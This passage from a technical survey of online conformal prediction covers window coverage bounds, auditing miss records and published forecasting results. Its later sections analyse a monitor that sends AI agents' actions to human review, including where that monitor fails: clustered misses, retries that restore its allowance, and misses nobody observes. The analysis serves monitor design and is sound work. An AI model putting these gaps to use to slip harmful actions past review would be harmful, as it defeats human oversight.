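misses, unless this exceeds T. If w is 0.0001 and μ is 10, the multiplier of alpha × T is 4, up to a constant factor. Allowing intervals 100 times as long as the benchmark lowers it to 2. A matching algorithm exists for μ above 3. It keeps an interval until that interval has missed more than alpha × T answers since the start of the record. It then takes the shortest interval that has not yet missed so many and stretches it by a factor of μ.

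Conversely, any method whose miss rate approaches alpha on every sequence, such as adaptive conformal inference, must output intervals far longer than the best fixed interval on some sequences.

That conclusion matters less to someone who wants coverage in every window, because the benchmark can offset misses in one period with extra coverage in another. In the example with spreading answers, the interval from 0 to 0.01 covers the whole first half and misses almost everything in the second. A method with a window guarantee can't do this, so we shouldn't expect its intervals to be as short as the benchmark's. The matching algorithm doesn't suit this user either. Its first interval is a single point, which it keeps until it has used all alpha × T allowed misses. With a 10% target miss rate and 10,000 rounds, it can begin with about 1,000 misses in a row.

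Srinivas also proves that guaranteeing interval length on all sequences leads to more misses on some stable data. For alpha below 1/4, if a method's average length is always within a factor μ of the benchmark, then on some independent and identically distributed data its misses must exceed alpha × T by a factor of, up to constants, the smaller of log(1/w)/log μ and log(1/alpha). Gui and colleagues showed that a sufficiently loose limit on the running total does not worsen performance on stable data by more than a constant factor. For interval length, there is no comparable way to keep the guarantee on all sequences and also do as well as possible on stable data.

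## How to measure local coverage in a record of predictions

A bound limits how far coverage in a window can stray from its target, but the actual deviation has to be measured from the record. For each round, an auditor needs to know whether the prediction set missed the outcome and how large the set was. It is harder to determine whether the worst window in the record is worse than chance alone would produce.

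### The audit in order

1. Fix the target miss rate, the window lengths and the first and last round before looking at the misses. An auditor who tries many lengths and reports only the worst result will find a bad window in almost any record.
2. For each window length, compute the local coverage error, which is the largest gap between the miss rate in a window and alpha, over all windows of that length. A running total of misses makes this quick, because the misses in a window are the total at its end minus the total just before its start. Keep the highest and lowest miss rates as well, since the error alone doesn't distinguish too many misses from too few.
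3. Plot the rolling miss rate and the average set size over the same windows, one above the other.
4. List the longest runs of misses with their dates.
5. Compare the results with what a perfectly calibrated predictor would produce by chance.

The third step matters because the local coverage error can be low for useless methods. At a 10% target, a method that always outputs the full set has an error of 0.10 at every window length. A method that outputs the empty set every tenth round and the full set otherwise has zero error on windows of 20 rounds. A perfectly calibrated predictor has a higher error than both on windows of 20, averaging about 0.134 in a record of 120 rounds.

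Full and empty sets should also be counted separately. A single infinite interval makes the average width infinite, while the median width can look normal even if 40% of the sets are full. Susmann and colleagues also suggest checking the path length, the sum of the absolute changes in width from one round to the next. A long path shows that the intervals alternate between narrow and wide, even if their average width is reasonable.

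### What chance alone produces

If the conditional miss rate is exactly alpha in every round, the misses are independent, each with probability alpha, and the number of misses in any one window follows a binomial distribution. With alpha at 0.1, a window of 20 rounds contains 2 misses on average, and 5 or more in about 4.3% of cases.

However, an audit is a search for the worst window, and a record of 120 rounds has 101 windows of 20 rounds. The following table shows the difference.

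| Misses in 20 rounds | Miss rate | Chance in one given window | Chance somewhere in 120 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 20% | 13% | 80% |
| 5 or more | 25% | 4.3% | 46% |
| 6 or more | 30% | 1.1% | 18% |
| 7 or more | 35% | 0.24% | 5% |
| 8 or more | 40% | 0.04% | 1% |

In about 61% of such records, the worst window has a miss rate of 20% or 25%, even though the predictor is perfect. Seven misses in a window would justify a closer look, and eight would be hard to attribute to chance in a single record. But in an audit of 400 records, about four should be expected to contain a window with eight misses.

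Runs of misses also need to be compared with those of a perfect predictor, which misses three times in a row in about 10% of 120-round records and four times in a row in about 1%. In a record of 10,000 rounds, its chance of missing five times in a row is about 9%.

A limit of eight misses usually detects severe failures but not mild ones. If the miss rate rises to 50% for 20 rounds, that window has an 87% chance of reaching eight misses, but if the rate rises only to 30%, the chance is 23%. A longer window is better at detecting a moderate rise that lasts, but it dilutes a short one.

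### Correcting for overlapping windows

The chance that at least one of the 101 windows has five misses is 46%. Treating the windows as independent would give 99%, which is too high because neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 rounds and so have nearly the same miss counts. Using only the six separate blocks of 20 would give 23%, which is too low because it leaves out clusters of misses that straddle a boundary between blocks.

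Statisticians call the highest count in any window of fixed length a scan statistic. They developed its theory to decide whether a cluster of events, such as cases of a disease, is more than a coincidence. *Corrected Discrete Approximations for the Conditional and Unconditional Distributions* (2016) describes an approximation by Joseph Naus as accurate. In the version for separate rounds, it starts from the exact probabilities, Q₂ and Q₃, that no window reaches the count in a record of two or three window lengths. For a record of T rounds and windows of k rounds,

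probability that no window reaches the count ≈ Q₂ × (Q₃/Q₂)^(T/k − 2).

For five misses in 20 rounds, Q₂ is 0.850 and Q₃ is 0.759. With T = 120, the formula gives 0.54, so the chance that some window has at least five misses is 46%.

Other approximations suit rarer counts. *Poisson approximation for two scan statistics with rates of convergence* (2014) derives one that comes very close to the true probabilities in its coin-flip example. *Approximation for the distribution of extremes of one dependent stationary sequences* (2012) adds an explicit limit on the error. Its method requires that the probability of the count occurring within roughly the first two window lengths be at most 10%. In the example, this holds for six misses but not for five.

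Simulation is simpler and more flexible. The auditor generates, say, 10,000 artificial records of the same length with independent misses at rate alpha, and computes the local coverage error of each. The share of artificial records with an error at least as large as the real one estimates the probability of seeing such an error by chance. To test several window lengths together, the auditor estimates this probability for each length, takes the smallest, and compares it with the smallest probability calculated the same way for each artificial record.

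The chance level depends on both the window and the record. These rounded figures for a 10% target come from the same kind of approximation:

| Rounds in the record | Window length | Typical local coverage error by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 13 points |
| 750 | 250 | 3 to 4 points |
| 3,000 | 100 | 9 points |
| 7,000 | 100 | 10 points |
| 7,000 | 250 | 6 points |

A second simulation at the method's actual miss rate helps to distinguish two faults. If the error is high compared with the simulation at a 10% miss rate but normal compared with the one at the actual rate, the only fault is that the method misses too often. If it is high compared with both, the misses are clustered.

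Results can also fall below the chance level, because a method that widens its sets after each miss can space its misses more evenly than coin flips would. This doesn't mean its individual sets are better than perfectly calibrated ones.

### The forecasting results of 2023

Bhatnagar and colleagues used the local coverage error to compare SAOCP, which combines experts that start at different times, with five other methods. Their largest tests used 414 hourly and 4,227 daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, scaled between 0 and 1. They tested the methods on the last 120 observations of each series, with a 90% coverage target and windows of 20 observations.

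The table gives the results on the hourly series for LGBM, a forecaster built from decision trees. Split conformal prediction weights all past scores equally when setting its threshold, while NExCP gives recent scores more weight. FACI, which combines several step sizes, adjusts the nominal level, while FACI-S adjusts the threshold directly. SF-OGD is SAOCP's expert run on its own. The last column, which is not part of the experiment, applies Naus's approximation to independent misses at each method's average miss rate.

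| Method | Coverage | Median width | Local coverage error | Chance level at the same miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 84.4% | 0.127 | 0.252 | 0.21 |
| NExCP | 87.5% | 0.134 | 0.197 | 0.16 |
| FACI | 86.6% | 0.113 | 0.180 | 0.18 |
| FACI-S | 88.3% | 0.128 | 0.163 | 0.15 |
| SF-OGD | 88.9% | 0.138 | 0.154 | 0.15 |
| SAOCP | 88.2% | 0.121 | 0.143 | 0.16 |

SAOCP's error of 0.143 is close to the 0.134 that a perfect predictor would average, so there was little room left to improve on these series. It is also slightly below what independent misses at SAOCP's own miss rate would produce. FACI's error of 0.180 is higher, but it is about what independent misses at FACI's higher miss rate would produce. Roughly half of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from their average coverage, not from how their misses cluster. FACI also had the narrowest intervals.

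The daily series were harder. The next table adds two forecasters, ARIMA (a classical time series model) and Prophet (which predicts directly from the date).

| Forecaster | Method | Coverage | Median width | Local coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBM | Split conformal | 76.9% | 0.184 | 0.466 |
| LGBM | FACI | 84.6% | 0.169 | 0.308 |
| LGBM | SAOCP | 86.9% | 0.162 | 0.213 |
| ARIMA | Split conformal | 89.6% | 0.122 | 0.290 |
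| ARIMA | FACI | 88.6% | 0.101 | 0.259 |
| ARIMA | SAOCP | 87.5% | 0.093 | 0.238 |
| Prophet | Split conformal | 59.9% | 0.349 | 0.614 |
| Prophet | FACI | 76.7% | 0.344 | 0.397 |
| Prophet | SAOCP | 86.7% | 0.349 | 0.172 |

With Prophet, SAOCP's error was again at the chance level for its miss rate, about 0.175. Split conformal prediction had the same median width but missed an average of about 14 of the 20 rounds in its worst window. With ARIMA, split conformal prediction covered 89.6% of the answers overall, almost exactly on target, but its local coverage error was about twice the chance level. SAOCP reduced the error only to 0.238, far above the 0.16 that independent misses would give.

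Part of the excess may come from forecasting in batches. For daily data, the forecaster predicted 30 days at once, and the methods updated their thresholds only after all 30 outcomes were known. Of the 101 windows of 20 days, 44 lie within one batch, so no method could react to a miss in one of these windows before the window ended. For hourly data, the batches had 24 rounds, and only 25 windows lie within one. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can miss together within a batch, because one unexpected event can affect many of the days. The chance levels are therefore only a rough basis for comparison in these experiments.

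### Images that become corrupted

The same researchers also tested a pretrained image classifier on a stream in which the level of corruption, such as blur or noise, changed every 500 images. In one version the level jumped between none and the most severe, and in the other it rose one step at a time. They tracked coverage over each window of 100 images and compared the average number of labels per prediction set with the best fixed size for the same window.

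SAOCP and SF-OGD stayed closest to 90% coverage, particularly just after sudden changes. When the corruption rose gradually, the other methods did worst at the first step, where the best set size changed most. All methods except split conformal prediction produced sets of similar size on average, but FACI, FACI-S and NExCP adjusted their set sizes more slowly. On the smaller image collection, SAOCP had slightly better local coverage than SF-OGD with sets of about the same size. On the larger one, their coverage was similar and SAOCP's sets tended to be smaller.

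Small differences between methods on such streams are weak evidence that one is better. With six levels of 500 images, a perfect predictor's coverage would typically be about 9 points off target in its worst window of 100. In the image test by Zhang and colleagues, coverage over the worst 100 images was 7 to 10 points off, depending on the method, so chance could account for most of the methods' ranking.

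In simulations by Susmann and colleagues with autocorrelated forecast errors, SAOCP covered slightly too little and had a longer path length than any other method tested. In a second simulation, the standard deviation of the errors jumped from 0.2 to 0.7 halfway through 500 rounds. SAOCP and SF-OGD then undercovered, while FACI and AgACI, another method that combines several step sizes, did not. SAOCP also had the longest path in their test on 19 influenza forecasting models, where SF-OGD's coverage was closest to target. The 2023 results make SAOCP a strong starting point, but not the best choice for every kind of data.

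### Recomputing old scores

None of these methods revises the past scores it uses for calibration. Suppose the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, and the forecaster relearns it within 50 rounds. The large errors from those 50 rounds remain among the past scores and keep the intervals wide long after the forecasts have improved.

*Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) presents RetroAdj, a method that recomputes old scores. In every round, RetroAdj refits the forecaster on roughly the latest 250 observations, then computes how well the refitted model would have predicted each of them if that observation had been left out. Scores from before or during a distribution shift thus get new values that reflect the current model.

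Refitting the model 250 times per round would be slow, but for some regression methods a formula gives the same result:

error with the observation left out = ordinary error / (1 − weight of the observation in its own fitted value).

If the ordinary error is 2 and the observation has a weight of 0.2 in its own fitted value, the left-out error is 2 / (1 − 0.2) = 2.5. This shortcut reduced the time for an update from 2.9 seconds to 1.4 milliseconds. Adaptive conformal inference or one of its variants still sets the nominal level, so the method keeps the corresponding long-run coverage guarantee.

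In two simulations, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after 250 rounds of initial data, and the test covered the next 750 rounds. The table shows averages over 50 runs for the same regression method with and without retrospective adjustment, with a target coverage of 90%.

| Rule for the nominal level | Simulation | Coverage and width without adjustment | Coverage and width with adjustment |
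|---|---|---|---|
| FACI | Linear | 95.2%, 4.16 | 90.4%, 2.92 |
| SAOCP | Linear | 94.5%, 3.87 | 91.3%, 3.04 |
| SF-OGD | Linear | 94.6%, 3.76 | 90.2%, 2.72 |
| FACI | Nonlinear | 93.5%, 2.64 | 90.1%, 2.15 |
| SAOCP | Nonlinear | 92.7%, 2.57 | 90.9%, 2.27 |
| SF-OGD | Nonlinear | 92.6%, 2.47 | 90.1%, 2.07 |

Recomputing the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. In the linear simulation, it narrowed the intervals by 21% to 30% and removed most of the overcoverage.

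RetroAdj also improved local coverage. Over rolling windows of 250 rounds, its coverage stayed near 90% after the change, while the unadjusted methods adapted poorly. On real data about crime rates, electricity prices and the share price of the insurer AIG around the 2008 crisis, the other methods' coverage dropped sharply and then recovered gradually, while RetroAdj's remained almost constant. However, a window of 250 rounds is long enough that it can hide a failure of 20 or 30 rounds.

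Another weakness of the comparison with SAOCP is that Jun and Ohn had it adjust the nominal level with a step size of 0.005, while the original adjusts the threshold with a much larger step. Bhatnagar and colleagues had found that FACI usually performed better locally when it adjusted the threshold directly, so the original SAOCP might have done better too.

Among these methods, RetroAdj has the best evidence for local coverage with narrow intervals, provided that the forecaster is a regression method for which the shortcut works. RetroAdj can't recompute the scores of a forecaster that it can't refit. For such forecasters, SAOCP has the best published worst-window results overall, usually with intervals as narrow as its competitors' or narrower. SF-OGD is simpler and came close to SAOCP on the hourly series. With Prophet, its error there was slightly lower than SAOCP's (0.138 against 0.143),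 but its intervals were wider (0.186 against 0.173). A direct comparison of RetroAdj and the original SAOCP by local coverage error would be more informative than the existing experiments.

### When outcomes arrive late

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study a version of adaptive conformal inference for forecasts made several rounds ahead. The outcome of round t adjusts the nominal level for round t + delay. With a delay of ten, round 1 affects round 11, which affects round 21, and so on. The method is therefore ten separate copies of adaptive conformal inference used in rotation, each updated in only one round in ten.

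The long-run bound for separate copies grows with the number of copies. With a starting level of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, each copy can have at most 21 misses too many or 181 too few since the first round, so ten copies can have 210 too many or 1,810 too few. The limit is looser for windows that start later, because each copy may have built up extra coverage by then. In such a window, each copy can have 201 excess misses, or 2,010 across all ten, and the longest possible run of misses grows from 223 to 2,230. Wang and Hyndman's bound grows by only one excess miss per round of delay. A designer who expects long delays and cares about the worst case should therefore prefer one shared threshold to separate copies.

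El Halabi and Brandt tested their method on simulated forecast errors, mostly with 7,000 rounds and delays of 1 to 40. They measured coverage in the worst windows of 100 and 250 rounds and averaged the results over ten runs. For each setting, they chose the step size in hindsight, mainly by a score that adds a penalty for misses to the interval width. A user who has to choose the step size in advance may therefore do worse.

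A delay made no difference to that score when the errors were independent. When they were persistent, local coverage generally worsened as the delay grew relative to the time the correlation took to fade, and at the same ratio it was worse for more persistent errors. When the errors alternated between calm and volatile periods, dividing them by their current volatility improved coverage in the worst windows in nearly all settings. The simulation used the true volatility, which a real forecaster would have to estimate.

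Sudden shifts caused deeper drops in coverage when the delay was longer. Suppose the average error jumps by four standard deviations and outcomes arrive 40 rounds late. About 99% of ordinary 90% intervals then miss, and no correction is possible for the first 40 rounds after the jump. A 100-round window that includes those rounds will contain about 40 misses from them alone, whatever the step size, which puts the miss rate 30 percentage points above the 10% target.

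El Halabi and Brandt measured recovery in the same experiments by coverage over the last 100 rounds. A burst of misses stays in that average for 100 rounds, even if the method recovers at once. After this jump, coverage took 102 rounds to recover with a delay of 1 and 114 with a delay of 40. Most of the 102 rounds may therefore reflect the measurement, which could make recovery look less sensitive to delay than it is. To time a recovery, an auditor should also look at the individual misses or use a much shorter window.

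### The newest window is the least visible

Late outcomes also limit what an audit can show. If outcomes arrive 24 rounds late, the latest window with a known miss rate ended 24 rounds ago. Suppose the newest 100 rounds contain 8 known misses among the 76 outcomes received. The final count could be anything from 8 to 32, so the window's miss rate may end up below its target or far above it. If the delay is at least as long as the window, the newest window has no known outcomes.

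Counting pending rounds as covered would make the miss rate appear to fall at the end of every plot. Leaving them out can also mislead when delays vary, because failures may come to light sooner or later than successes. It is safer to plot the lowest and highest possible miss rates for incomplete windows, and to compute the local coverage error only from complete ones. (Outcomes that never arrive are a separate problem, since waiting doesn't help.)

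The delay adds to the time before an alarm. If an auditor raises an alarm at eight misses in 20 rounds and every set starts to miss, the alarm comes after eight rounds without a delay and after 32 with a delay of 24 rounds. The set sizes are known immediately, so a sudden change in them can give an earlier warning. But if the sets keep their usual size while the forecasts go wrong, the failure doesn't appear in the coverage record until the outcomes arrive.

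## How to judge a window guarantee on a monitor of AI systems

Suppose a company runs AI agents that take 100,000 actions a day, such as editing files and making payments, and about 100 of them are harmful. Before an action runs, a monitor gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A human reviews every action that scores above a review threshold and blocks the harmful ones. A miss is a harmful action that runs without review. The company wants at most 10 misses, or 1%, in any 1,000 consecutive harmful actions, which is about ten days' worth.

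This monitor is an online conformal method in which a lower threshold catches more. Reviewing every action corresponds to the full set, and reviewing none to the empty set. After each harmful action, the monitor applies the usual update with the sign reversed:

next review threshold = review threshold − step size × (miss − 0.01).

With a step size of 0.05, this update alone allows up to 10 + 21 = 31 misses in 1,000 harmful actions, so the monitor also uses the counting rule. If it missed 10 of the last 999 harmful actions, it sends everything to review until the oldest of those misses leaves the window. If reviewers never err and every miss is discovered immediately, the limit holds whatever the agents do.

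### What counts as a round

A round here is a harmful action. Counting all actions would change the promise, because harm is rare. Suppose that on one day the monitor sends 5,000 actions to review and misses 40 of the 100 harmful ones:

| Misses as a share of | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 40% |
| All actions | 0.04% |
| Actions that ran without review | 0.042% |

A monitor that reviewed nothing would miss 0.1% of all actions, well within a 1% limit on that measure.

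*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, calibrates a threshold so that, if the data are exchangeable, the harmful actions it lets run make up on average at most a chosen share of all proposed actions. The paper describes a 1% setting as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, which is a stronger claim. If the safeguard lets 200 of 1,000 proposed actions run and 10 of those are harmful, the harmful ones are 1% of the proposed actions but 5% of those that ran.

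A round can also be a whole sequence of steps. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors that read a model's internal activations, cites a method that flags an output sequence if any step crosses a threshold. Under this rule, one alarm at the last of 50 harmful steps covers all 50. The same paper cites evidence that a monitor can rank risky runs well without giving a useful first alert at a low false-alarm rate.

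Counting only harmful actions has a drawback too, because the window then doesn't cover a fixed length of time. If the agents improve until only one action a day is harmful, a window of 1,000 rounds covers almost three years.

### What published methods guarantee

Several recent safeguards use a threshold set once, from labelled examples. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a language model's output as it appears, with a threshold that keeps the monitor's risk below a target either on average or with high probability. Like ordinary conformal prediction, this kind of calibration assumes that new data will resemble the old.

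Other work adjusts the threshold during use. *Green SARC* (2026), which describes a system for limiting the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, compared a fixed conformal bound with adaptive conformal inference at a 90% coverage target. After calibration on short conversations, the fixed bound covered 98.8% of the data from long ones, so it would have rejected work needlessly. The adaptive version, with a step size of 0.02, brought coverage back to 90.0%. The any-window bound for that step size allows up to 51 excess misses in any window, provided the method uses full and empty sets at the extremes. The experiment tested the calibration, which the system's runtime gate did not yet use.

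Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, predict an upper limit for the risk score of a language model's next response. They prove the same long-run bound for every way of weighting past prompts, so the long-run average cannot show which weighting is best. Every online method reached the target in their tests on question answering and toxic text, so they also compared intervention rates and the violation rates after a shift and in the worst window. The intervention rate is the share of steps where a high predicted risk triggers an action such as human review. Giving more weight to similar prompts brought no consistent gain. At equal sharpness, the violation rate after a shift with this weighting was within 0.55 percentage points of the rate with plain adaptive conformal inference.

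Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, study a language model that can answer "I don't know" and learns from users' thumbs up or down. Their method limits the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The excess over the target shrinks roughly like 1/√T, even if the questions depend on the model's earlier behaviour. But the theorem bounds this excess only over the whole record. For 10,000 answered questions, one term of the bound alone allows 100 excess errors, which could all come in a row.

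### Bursts of misses

The company's limit allows ten misses in a row. All ten could be steps of a single task that takes a few minutes, and the monitor would catch nothing in that time.

A second, shorter window works better than a ban on three misses in a row. If the monitor may miss at most 2 of any 100 harmful actions, ten misses must be spread over at least 402 harmful actions, or about four days. The ban would hardly help, because the monitor could repeatedly miss two harmful actions and catch one, which fits ten misses into 14 harmful actions.

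The shorter window requires more review. If the monitor's own threshold misses 0.5% of harmful actions, and the misses are independent, then by Erlang's formula full review is in force about 1.8% of the time under the original limit and 7.7% under the limit of 2 in 100. The second figure means more than 7,000 additional reviews on an average day. Even the limit of 2 in 100 would not prevent a single catastrophic miss.

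Ten misses followed by 990 catches can also repeat forever without breaking the limit, so the same failure could recur every ten days, or 36 times a year. To prevent this, the company could add a longer window with a lower rate, such as at most 30 misses in any 10,000 harmful actions, which allows three bursts in about 100 days. But if all three come in the first three weeks, the monitor has to review everything for the next 80 days, or about 8 million actions. It may take less work to find out what the missed actions have in common and give that kind of action its own threshold.

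### Costly actions and neglected tasks

Suppose 990 of the 1,000 harmful actions would cost $100 each, and the other 10 would cost $1 million each. A monitor that misses exactly those 10 stays within its limit but lets through 99% of the damage.

The company can weight each miss by its cost, with $1 million counting as 1, and limit the total weight in the window. With a limit of 2, the monitor can miss at most two of the $1 million actions. Once less than 1 of that limit remains, the monitor must review every action, because the next one might cost the maximum. The company still needs the limit on the number of misses, because missing all 990 cheap actions would add only 0.099 to the total weight.

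If these weights go into the threshold update, the review threshold can also rise after a miss. Suppose the target is an average loss of 0.001 per round. A $100 miss has a loss of only 0.0001, so the update raises the threshold. After 10,000 such misses, it would take about nine misses with a loss of 1 to bring the threshold back down. Such small losses break a condition of the theorem by Feldman and colleagues, which requires the loss to exceed the target when a method covers nothing. The designer can solve the problem by capping the threshold where the monitor reviews nothing. The cap only discards increases in the threshold, so it cannot loosen the limit on losses.

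The weights also need a maximum. On this scale, every loss of $1 million or more gets the maximum weight of 1, so an action that costs $100 million counts no more than one that costs $1 million. Rescaling so that only losses of $100 million or more get a weight of 1 would divide the weight of every loss up to $1 million by 100.

Misses can also concentrate in one kind of task. If 50 of the 1,000 harmful actions are payments and all ten misses are among them, the monitor misses 20% of harmful payments and no other harmful actions. Lai and Raskutti (2026) explain in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* that a method with one calibration for all inputs can be too cautious on easy inputs and not cautious enough on hard ones.

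High average coverage can hide low coverage for some items. In an experiment in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* that forecast daily sales of individual shop items, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.4% of outcomes overall, but only 57.9% for the worst-covered tenth of items. With 600 rounds per item, if misses were independent, chance would account for only about two points of that gap. A method that gave more weight to similar items and adapted to each item's misses raised coverage for the worst tenth to 84.7%.

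A monitor can likewise have a separate threshold and limit for each kind of task. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) uses ordinary calibration to do this for each role that a field in an agent's tool call can play. Its formula conservatively adds one violation to those in the calibration data, so a role with a 1% risk budget needs at least 99 labelled examples, even if none is a violation. Roles that cannot support their own threshold share one.

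Small groups are also a problem for window guarantees. If only five payments a day are harmful, a window of 1,000 harmful payments takes 200 days. The company also has to keep an overall limit, because if 20 kinds of task are each separately allowed 10 misses in 1,000 of their own harmful actions, the monitor could miss 200 harmful actions in a row.

### Full review and overloaded reviewers

After ten consecutive misses, the monitor reviews everything until it has caught 990 more harmful actions, which means about 990,000 reviews in ten days. A team that can review 5,000 actions a day would need 198 days to complete them. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, notes that sending every case to a human may be safe but is not useful. Among the thresholds that meet its risk target, it picks one that balances the measured risk against the number of abstentions, repeated searches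 and human reviews.

Overloaded reviewers may also make mistakes. If they catch only 98% of the harmful actions they review, they miss 2% even when they review every action, so no threshold can keep the miss rate at 1%.

A designer might protect the reviewers by keeping the threshold above a fixed minimum, but this can destroy the guarantee. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a related problem. Its method chooses a subset of options, such as which drivers to notify about a ride request, and receives feedback only on whether the choice succeeded and what it cost. A penalty for failure rises after each failure and falls after each success. When the penalty reaches an upper limit, the method chooses every option, which is certain to succeed. The usual summing argument then bounds the excess failures in every window.

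Many similar algorithms instead cap the penalty, so they don't count further failures while it is at the cap. Gollapudi and colleagues construct an example in which a cheap option always works and then suddenly stops. Suppose this option costs half as much as the certain option and has worked 4,000 times, and the penalty is capped at 2. Their result implies that the capped algorithm never switches to the certain option during an outage of 1,000 rounds, so it fails in every round. With a 90% success target and a step size of 0.1, their own method would choose the certain option after at most 23 consecutive failures.

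A monitor can also limit the number of reviews directly. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026), a classifier that needs little compute decides which inputs to pass to a model that needs more. The user can guarantee either a maximum share of calls to the second model or a maximum error rate, and the method then optimises the other. The guarantee assumes that inputs are independent draws from one distribution. On arbitrary data, no monitor can guarantee both limits, because any action that skips review might be harmful.

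When reviewers are at capacity, the company can still slow the agents down. If the agents took 5,000 actions a day and the same share were harmful, they would need 198 days to reach 990 harmful actions. The allowance therefore recovers only as fast as the reviewers can work.

The system's own decisions can also create easy rounds. In conformal decision theory, Lekeufack and colleagues adjust decisions instead of prediction sets, and limit the average loss over whatever situations those decisions lead to. They simulated a robot crossing a crowded scene, with a target average distance of 2 metres from the nearest pedestrian. With the smallest step size, the average distance was 3.3 metres, but the robot still collided with someone, because time spent far from people offset the close encounters. Larger step sizes avoided collisions. In the company's monitor, software that automatically retries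 blocked actions could create easy rounds. If it retries one action 990 times and the monitor catches every attempt, the catches can restore the whole allowance within minutes. Counting all attempts at the same action as one round prevents this, but the company then needs a reliable way to recognise repeats.

### When only reviewed actions have labels

So far we have assumed that the company discovers every miss. But nobody reviews a missed harmful action, so the company may never learn of it. If it learns of no misses, its record contains only catches. After each catch, the update raises the review threshold by 0.0005, so 2,000 catches are enough to move it from 0 to 1. As the threshold rises, the monitor reviews fewer actions, while its recorded miss rate stays at zero.

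*Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) studies this kind of feedback. The name comes from a problem in which a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Similarly, a bank immediately learns whether a transaction is fraudulent only if it investigates.

The panel data paper proves how little such a record can reveal. Suppose the outcome becomes known with probability π, and the miss rate when it is known is m. The true miss rate can then be anywhere from

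π × m to π × m + (1 − π).

If outcomes are known in 20% of rounds and 1% of those are misses, the true miss rate lies between 0.2% and 80.2%. Every rate in that range is consistent with the same observations, so more data of the same kind cannot narrow the range. A monitor's miss rate is even harder to bound because the number of harmful actions is also unknown. A day with 100 catches might have had 100 harmful actions or 10,000.

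Revealing outcomes at random, independently of whether the set missed, avoids this problem. The average miss probability over all rounds then approaches alpha, though more slowly when fewer outcomes are revealed. If the chance of a reveal depends on the outcome, the average can be off by up to (1 − π) × (1 − alpha), or 79 percentage points in this example. The paper's method still worked in tests with outcome-dependent reveals, but an operator cannot tell from the record whether a real system resembles those tests.

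Much of the recent work on limited feedback assumes more information than the monitor has. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, the method receives the true answer only if the set contains it, but is otherwise told that the set missed. The method of Gollapudi and colleagues also receives notice of every failure, yet its window bound is loose for strict targets. At a 99% success rate, with costs between 0 and 1 and the settings from their efficiency theorem, the bound permits about 100√T excess failures in any window of a run of T rounds, so it rules out nothing when T is 10,000 or less.

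### Random audits

The company can find some of the misses by auditing each unreviewed action with a fixed probability. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, provide an update for this kind of feedback, which they developed for robots that learn from occasional human corrections. In rounds with a label, it is

next threshold = threshold + (step size / reveal probability) × (miss − alpha),

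and otherwise the threshold stays the same. If the reveal probability is 10%, each label counts ten times, so on average the threshold moves as it would with all labels.

Their coverage theorem is written as a bound for every record, but it can hold only on average over the random reveals. Suppose alpha is 0.1, scores lie between 0 and 1, the step size is 1 and the reveal probability is 10%. The printed bound on the coverage gap after 20 rounds is then 55 percentage points. But with probability 12%, no label arrives in those 20 rounds. In that case, if the threshold starts at 0 and every score is 1, all 20 sets miss and the gap is 90 points. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) states the guarantee for this kind of update in terms of the random reveals, which is the safer reading. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*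 (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) combines long-run coverage with low regret in the same setting.

For a window of 1,000 harmful actions, audits are a blunt instrument. The table assumes that the monitor leaves 95,000 actions a day unreviewed.

| Audit probability | Audits per day | Chance of finding none of 10 misses | Chance of finding none of 50 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 90% | 61% |
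| 5% | 4,750 | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 35% | 0.5% |

With 1% audits, the company would probably find no misses even in a window with five times the permitted number. Audits are more informative over a year. If the monitor misses 365 of 36,500 harmful actions, the company would find about 18 of the misses with 5% audits and estimate the miss rate at 1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.23 percentage points.

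However, audits cannot enforce the original limit when the data are arbitrary. As with delayed outcomes, the counting rule would have to count every action with an unknown outcome as a miss. The agents could then take only about ten unchecked actions in every million.

Reacting to audit findings can also make the monitor review everything for long periods. At a 5% audit probability, each miss that an audit finds counts as 20 misses. If the review threshold is at 0.5, one finding shifts it enough that the monitor reviews everything for the next 980 harmful actions, or about ten days. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect in Amazon share price data with 10% of labels revealed. At their largest step size, dividing by the reveal probability made the intervals much wider, while smaller step sizes kept the intervals tight and coverage at the desired level.

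The labels may be wrong. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a review process in which a human and a language model label sampled conversations independently. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides, and senior annotators check a sample of the decisions. If the human and the model make the same mistake, their wrong label becomes final unless the senior annotators catch it.

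### Labels only in rounds without a prediction

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting very close to the company's monitor. In each round, the method either outputs a prediction set or obtains the true answer, never both, so it gets no feedback on whether its sets contained the true answer. One example in the paper is a cheap safety monitor that either handles an input itself or passes it to a human or a stronger model.

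In a run of T rounds, the method asks for the answer in each round with probability 1/T^(1/3), which is 5% when T is 8,000. It uses each answer to work out how well every possible threshold would have done, and gives more weight to the better ones. A threshold gets a reward of 0 if its set misses the answer. If the set covers the answer, the reward is 1 for the lowest threshold and falls to a chosen value β for the full set.

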